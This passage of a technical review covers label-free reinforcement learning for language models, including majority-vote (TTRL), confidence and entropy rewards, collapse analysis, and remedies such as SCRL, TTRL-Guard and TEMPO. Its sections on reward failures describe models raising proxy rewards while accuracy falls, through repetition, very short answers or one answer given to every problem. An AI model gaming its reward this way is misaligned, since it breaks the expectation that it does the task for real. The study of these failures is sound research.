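The counterpart in image classification is ReMixMatch with the wrong class proportions. Repeated prompting can match it exactly. Suppose 5 of 512 sequences are malicious and a prompt has to contain 64 "suspicious" and 64 "safe" examples, as the half-and-half rule of Shrivastava and colleagues would require. At least 59 of the 64 "suspicious" labels must then be wrong. The parallel with CCS is looser because its loss has no term for class proportions. Its assumption of balance comes from subtracting averages, so the damage can depend on which class is missing.

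### Questions without a right answer

For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct label, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the political claims. They measured how well a method did this by the share of the total variation in scores that came from within the maths solutions. If both groups have the same average, this share is 50% when their scores are equally spread out and 80% when the maths scores are spread twice as widely.

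No label-free method reached 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions well. Repeated prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some other methods learned mainly to tell maths from politics.

Confidence is a poor guide when a claim has no correct answer. The right response is then to give both texts a probability of 0.5, but the CCS loss for doing so is 0.25. Entropy minimization likewise penalizes uncertainty about a photograph that really is ambiguous. Oliver and colleagues' example of strangers' faces is a closer parallel, but a stranger's photograph does have a correct answer, "none of these", and a labelled set could include examples of it. For some of the questions that label-free methods are meant to handle, people may not know whether a correct answer exists.

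Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One combined the predictions of many probes, in the hope that at least some of them tracked truth. The other trained a probe on both the CCS loss and labelled examples of the easy number task, which amounts to semi-supervised learning with labels from a different task. Both helped in some tests, but neither helped reliably across the three challenges.

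## Majority votes and confidence as training rewards for language models

ICM and repeated prompting assign labels to existing claims. A language model can also write its own answers and train on a reward that depends only on how often those answers agree or how confident the model was in them.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. On maths problems, the reward usually comes from comparing the model's final answer with the correct one. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a majority vote instead. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, describe the loop:

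1. Have the model write several answers to an unlabelled problem.
2. Treat the most common final answer as the label.
3. Give each answer that matches it a reward of +1 and every other answer −1.
4. Subtract the average reward for that problem and divide by the standard deviation.
5. Change the weights so that answers with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely.
6. Repeat with the updated model.

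Suppose five of eight answers are "12", two are "15" and one is "20". After step 4, each "12" has a value of +0.77 and each of the others has a value of −1.29, whether or not 12 is correct. If all eight answers agree, all the values are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The label in step 2 is a hard pseudo-label, because with enough samples the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. Other methods reward confidence directly. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) rewarded low entropy in the model's predictions of each next token (a word or part of one). This is Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy term, applied to possible next tokens instead of classes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces the confidence rewards to this earlier work on classifiers.

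The early gains were large. According to Vakada and colleagues, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, by about 211% relative to its starting accuracy. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on the same model and raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 46.5% to 85.7%. In both cases the model trained on the test problems, without their answers. Vakada and colleagues also trained only about 100,000 of Qwen2.5-7B's parameters on MATH-500, and the model's accuracy on 4,500 other problems rose from 46.3% to 70.9%.

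### How a vote changes the probabilities

He and colleagues worked out what the majority-vote reward does to a single problem. They assume that each round produces the model that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ current model)

The KL divergence penalizes moving away from the current model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The solution multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If the most common answer has probability p and a reward of 1, and all other answers have a reward of 0, its new probability is

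p′ = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

The odds of that answer, p/(1−p), grow by a factor of exp(1/β), so its logit rises by 1/β. The table shows what happens with β = 1 when the most common answer is wrong.

| Round | Probability of the wrong answer | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 3.20 |

A correct answer that started at 0.55 would follow the same path.

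He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1 if the most common answer never changes and every update makes some progress. With full updates like those in the table, the remaining gap is eventually multiplied by exp(−1/β) each round. They checked this on four problems, training a separate copy of the model on each with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from 7% to 15% at the start to 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps.

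The calculation penalizes distance from the latest model, so the wrong answer's probability can keep rising. If it always penalized distance from the starting model, that probability would stay at 0.77. Training code often uses a fixed reference, but with a much smaller β. He et al. tried β = 0.005, which by the same formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰. This penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, and most of their runs used no penalty.

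Real training also takes a small gradient step each round instead of jumping to the solution. With two possible answers and many samples, the normalized rewards push the leading answer's logit up by √(p(1−p)), where p is that answer's probability. This push is 0.50 at p = 0.55 and still 0.10 at p = 0.99, compared with only 0.01 for an ordinary hard pseudo-label at p = 0.99. Majority-vote training therefore keeps strengthening answers that are already nearly certain.

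With few samples, the vote is partly a matter of luck. If the right answer has a probability of 0.45 and the only wrong one 0.55, eight samples still elect the right answer 39% of the time, with ties broken at random. With 32 samples, the figure is below 30%. More samples help only when the right answer is ahead. If it leads its closest rival by a margin Δ, Vakada and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong vote among G samples and K possible answers is at most

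(K−1) × exp(−GΔ²/2)

For two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, this limit is 28% with 64 samples and 0.6% with 256. If the more probable answer is wrong, extra samples likewise make a wrong vote more certain. This may partly explain why training collapsed sooner with more samples in He and colleagues' experiments. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer.

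### Why accuracy falls instead of levelling off

If training sharpened the answers to each problem separately, the model would end up as accurate as the starting model's majority votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on each of two problems and 0.3 on a third, and each problem has only one plausible wrong answer. Average accuracy would rise from 50% to 67% and then stay there.

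Training with a majority-vote reward can improve accuracy more than majority voting alone. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 56.0% before training and 65.5% with majority voting alone. When Vakada and colleagues trained all its weights with the majority-vote reward, it reached 83.8%. Learning from one problem must have changed the answers to others, though some of the change may just have been giving final answers in the expected format.

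Rewarding a model for matching the majority vote can eventually make it less accurate. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, rewards based on majority votes worked as well as rewards based on correct answers, or better, on three sets of competition problems. Later, accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, much like the rise and fall in image adaptation. They varied four settings, including the number of samples and the randomness of the answers, and accuracy eventually declined in nearly every run. With the most stable combination they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

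That was only about four passes through the data, so each problem had contributed to about four updates. In the single-problem tests, the leading answer needed about 20 updates to reach 80% to 91%, even with far more samples per update, so repeated sharpening of the same problems can't explain the collapse.

In a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, all samples for a problem agreed with each other by step 180. By step 200, almost none of the rewards matched those that the correct answers would have given, so the model was giving unanimous wrong answers. At 64 problems per step, it hadn't finished its first pass through the training data, so it had not trained on these problems before. Training on other problems had changed its answers to these through the shared weights.

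Training on one problem at a time produced far less change. He and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems, this time with a confidence reward. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became more confident in its initial answer.

The size of the training set also mattered. The next table covers runs of 600 steps with 32 problems per step. "Failure" means the reward rose while the answers got worse.

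| Problems in the training set | Times each problem appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Failure |
| 2,048 | 9 | Failure |
| 8,192 | 2 | Failure |
| 16,384 | 1 | Failure |

The result was the same across three random seeds for the sets of 32, 128 and 512 problems. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Training on a small set may also stop by itself, because the normalized rewards are all zero once the samples for each problem agree. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree.

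Training on a small set of problems did not harm accuracy elsewhere, even when the majority votes were wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answers were almost all wrong, usually with over 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, every majority answer was wrong, yet accuracy on other competition problems rose. Similarly, Tent improved a classifier even after Press and colleagues removed the images it had classified correctly.

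In a related test, training on any one of six problems with mostly wrong labels led the model to solve two others that it had previously got wrong. The model had also learned to solve both when it trained on them alone, so it was probably already close to solving them. Early gains like these are poor evidence that the votes are correct.

### How each reward fails

He et al. compared five label-free rewards on the same model and data. All five favour confident answers, but a model can increase them in different undesirable ways.

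| Reward for an answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 if it matches the majority, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty: average distance of the next-token predictions from a uniform distribution | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Low average entropy of the next-token predictions | Repetition |
| High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |

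The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with every token. A careful solution of 200 tokens at 0.99 each has a probability of 0.13, while a ten-token guess at 0.95 each has 0.60. Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short answers but rewards padding. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 400 tokens of perfectly predictable repetition lowers the average to 0.1.

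Majority voting avoids both problems because it scores only the final answer. But a model can also earn this reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as the model moved towards a single output and agreement became almost perfect. This is the same collapse as when a classifier labels every photograph a cat, except that here there are no labelled examples to counteract it.

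Self-certainty looked fairly safe as a reward in a comparison by He and colleagues, which covered one pass through the data, or about 270 steps. Rahman and colleagues trained with it for longer on 1,024 problems, and training collapsed in every setting they tried.

### Which models last longest

The starting model affected when training collapsed more than most training settings did. Under the majority-vote reward, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A model about the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had also been trained on a stronger model's worked solutions kept over 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Qwen3-1.7B lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B, so larger models were not always more stable. Most of the models in these experiments came out in 2024 or 2025 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the exact collapse times are weak evidence about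 today's strongest systems.

He et al. propose choosing a model for ordinary reinforcement learning by when it collapses. With settings that hasten failure, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from training with correct answers. The test requires the correct answers because they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct, although they describe the test as label-free.

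Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting improved only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training. To give Llama-3.2-3B a similar start, they trained it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions to 43,500 problems, keeping only solutions with a correct final answer. Majority voting then improved its accuracy, while the standard instruction-trained version stayed flat or got worse. The same preparation with final solutions but no reasoning didn't help. Most of the useful supervision therefore comes before the voting starts, and some of it depends on correct answers.

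### Stricter votes and negative labels

Dividing by the standard deviation gives weak majorities a large influence. If a share f of the samples matches the vote, each matching sample has a weight of √((1−f)/f). When four of 32 samples agree, each has a weight of 2.65. When 28 agree, each has a weight of 0.38, although that vote is much more likely to be right.

Yan and colleagues designed SCRL to avoid rewarding weak majorities. Like a confidence threshold, it rejects doubtful pseudo-labels, but it also looks for answers that are probably wrong:

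1. Accept the most common answer as the label only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 points.
2. Mark an answer as wrong if it has less than 12.5% of the samples and the model was at least as uncertain as average while writing it.
3. Reward accepted answers in proportion to their share, and penalize the answers marked as wrong.
4. Subtract a small amount for above-average uncertainty.

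Suppose a model's 32 sampled answers to a problem split into groups of 11, 9, 9 and 3. TTRL would reward the answer with 11 samples, but SCRL would accept no answer as correct because the largest group has only 34% of the samples. SCRL can still label the answer with three samples as wrong and discourage it. On one set of competition problems, these negative labels were nearly always correct. This makes sense, since a problem has one right answer and many wrong ones.

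The results below are percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 samples per problem. Minerva contains physics-based maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Test set | Before training | TTRL | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 4.6 | 16.8 | 26.9 |
| AMC | 34.0 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| MATH-500 | 46.5 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| Minerva | 10.1 | 14.5 | 41.6 |
| GPQA | 23.0 | 25.5 | 25.4 |

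Most of SCRL's average advantage comes from Minerva, where TTRL's accuracy peaked at 14.5% and then fell sharply. SCRL prevented that fall for the whole run of ten passes through the problems. The other large gain was on AIME 2025, the hardest of the competition sets, where the votes were most often split.

Rejecting weak votes wasn't enough by itself. In tests with Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025, SCRL scored 8.4% with negative labels and 1.2% without them, which was below TTRL's 2.6%. On the easier AMC problems, dropping the strict rule for accepting labels made almost no difference.

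SCRL can also be too strict. With Qwen2.5-3B on Minerva, it scored 29.5%, while TTRL scored 31.6%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of physics and to correct answers written in different forms, which split the vote so that no answer passed the threshold.

None of these test sets has more than about 500 problems. The failures that He and colleagues reported began at around that size, so it is unclear whether SCRL would prevent a collapse on thousands of problems or only delay it.

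### Watching for right answers that disappear

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on many individual problems falls. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem through TTRL with three models. Overall, 44.5% of the problems had reliably correct votes from start to finish, the models learned to solve only 0.7%, and their accuracy dropped on 21.6%.

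The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, accuracy dropped on 53.8% of the problems for Llama-3.2-3B but on only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so many of its losses must have been partial.

On the problems that Llama eventually got wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Before the right answer disappeared, the winning answer often changed from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues call the frequency of these changes the flip rate. It can be measured without labels, and it fell before accuracy did. A falling flip rate can therefore be a warning sign that the model is settling on its answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers are right.

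Their method, TTRL-Guard, lowers the reward while a problem's most common answer keeps changing. During the same period, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes, so that a correct minority answer can survive. If a problem once had competing answers and now has a dominant one, the method skips some of the updates on it. This also slows learning on problems where the dominant answer is correct.

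TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy over four sets of maths problems from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. For Llama, it cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

### Fixing the votes

In work on repeated labelling with a language model, labelling everything once and keeping those labels avoided collapse. He et al. tried a similar approach with majority votes. They had the model answer 1,024 problems, took one vote on each, and made 1,024 updates from those answers. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three sets of competition problems fell to zero.

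This is a harsh test of fixed labels because the answers were fixed too. The model kept learning, one problem at a time, from text that an earlier version of itself had written. In ordinary voting runs, updating on one problem at a time while reusing older answers caused collapse within 20 steps, so stale answers may have caused the damage here. Fixing the votes did not protect the model in these conditions, but a fairer test would score newly generated answers against the old votes.

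Rahman and colleagues did generate new answers, using fixed labels that were partly correct. They replaced a share of the correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer to the same problem. Qwen models still improved on maths and science when up to 70% of the labels were wrong, while the performance of Llama models suffered at 50%. Fixed labels may therefore be safer than votes that change with the model, even when only 30% of them are correct. This could be because the labels stayed fixed or because some were certain to be right, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

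Another option is to limit which weights can change, which helped Tent. Vakada and colleagues added a trainable constant to each of 28 layers and froze the rest of the model. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B reached 76.7% on MATH-500, compared with 77.0% when they trained all its weights. Both runs lasted only 200 steps and neither collapsed, so it's unclear whether the restriction would prevent collapse later in training.

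### Asking a second model

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards a language model's answer by the average log-probability that a different language model assigns to the answer's tokens. This reward works for open-ended requests, where there is no short final answer to vote on.

The trained models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger Gemma model scored the answers. Two other language models then compared answers from before and after training. In a test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the trained model won the following share of comparisons, counting ties as half.

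| Source of the reward | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| A second model with random weights | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% |
| The best second model | 70.0% |

Random weights do not measure quality, so the first row shows how much improvement can come from the training procedure alone. Most of the remaining improvement did not require a second model, but using an independent one added another seven points.

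Using a second model still leaves pressure towards a single answer. If this reward were the only objective, the best strategy would be to always give the response to which the second model assigns the highest probability. Mistakes that both models share would also earn high rewards. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse, but they did not test long training runs. Their second model was also larger and already trained to follow instructions, so the method partly passes on what that model learned from its own supervision.

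### Checks from outside the vote

Some answers are much easier to check than to find, as in the Countdown puzzle, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 3 × 7 + 10 = 31). In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model proposed solutions, judged in a separate prompt whether they were correct, and was trained on those judgements. The share of correct rewards dropped at around step 200, as the model produced wrong answers that passed its own check, but then recovered and stayed above half. Accuracy kept rising and ended well above that of a model trained with a confidence reward.

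He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the judge is the model itself. Its reliability depended on the model's skill and the wording of the check. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two prompts, while the instruction-trained version succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to over 80%. A calculator could check every Countdown answer exactly. Program tests and proof checkers can similarly check other tasks, and unlike a majority vote, they don't change as the model trains.

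Where no such check exists, labelled problems can keep the reward accurate. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO*, first train a model on maths problems with known answers, along with a second network, the critic, that predicts whether an answer is correct. They then alternate between two steps:

1. Update the critic on the model's latest answers to labelled problems.
2. Train the model on unlabelled problems, using the critic's predictions as rewards.

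This is semi-supervised learning again, with the labelled examples now correcting the reward. The table compares TEMPO with TTRL, both starting from the same models. The last column gives results on a competition that was not in the unlabelled training set. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | AIME 2024, average accuracy | AIME 2024, at least one of eight attempts right | AIME 2026, average accuracy |
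|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO3-7B, labels only | 33.0 | 56.1 | 26.7 |
| OLMO3-7B, TTRL | 40.8 | 45.6 | 22.8 |
| OLMO3-7B, TEMPO | 51.1 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, labels only | 26.3 | 53.0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, TTRL | 29.0 | 30.0 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, TEMPO | 42.7 | 61.1 | 24.2 |

After training with TTRL, Qwen3-8B did almost no better with eight attempts than with one, because it nearly always repeated the same answer. Its accuracy also fell on the competition it hadn't trained on. TEMPO improved all three measures for both models.

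TEMPO kept improving over 350 steps, while TTRL levelled off and then collapsed. When Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the critic, progress stalled after about 100 steps because the critic had learned to evaluate an earlier version of the model. Training on the unlabelled problems also helped. From the same starting point, TEMPO gained more than 15 points, while another 200 steps on the labelled problems alone brought almost no gain.

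TEMPO comes closest to preventing the fall, but it needs correct answers throughout training, and its labelled problems were similar to the unlabelled ones. Its advantage was less consistent outside maths. On graduate-level science questions that neither method used for training, Qwen3-8B scored 41.1% after TTRL and 37.2% after TEMPO.
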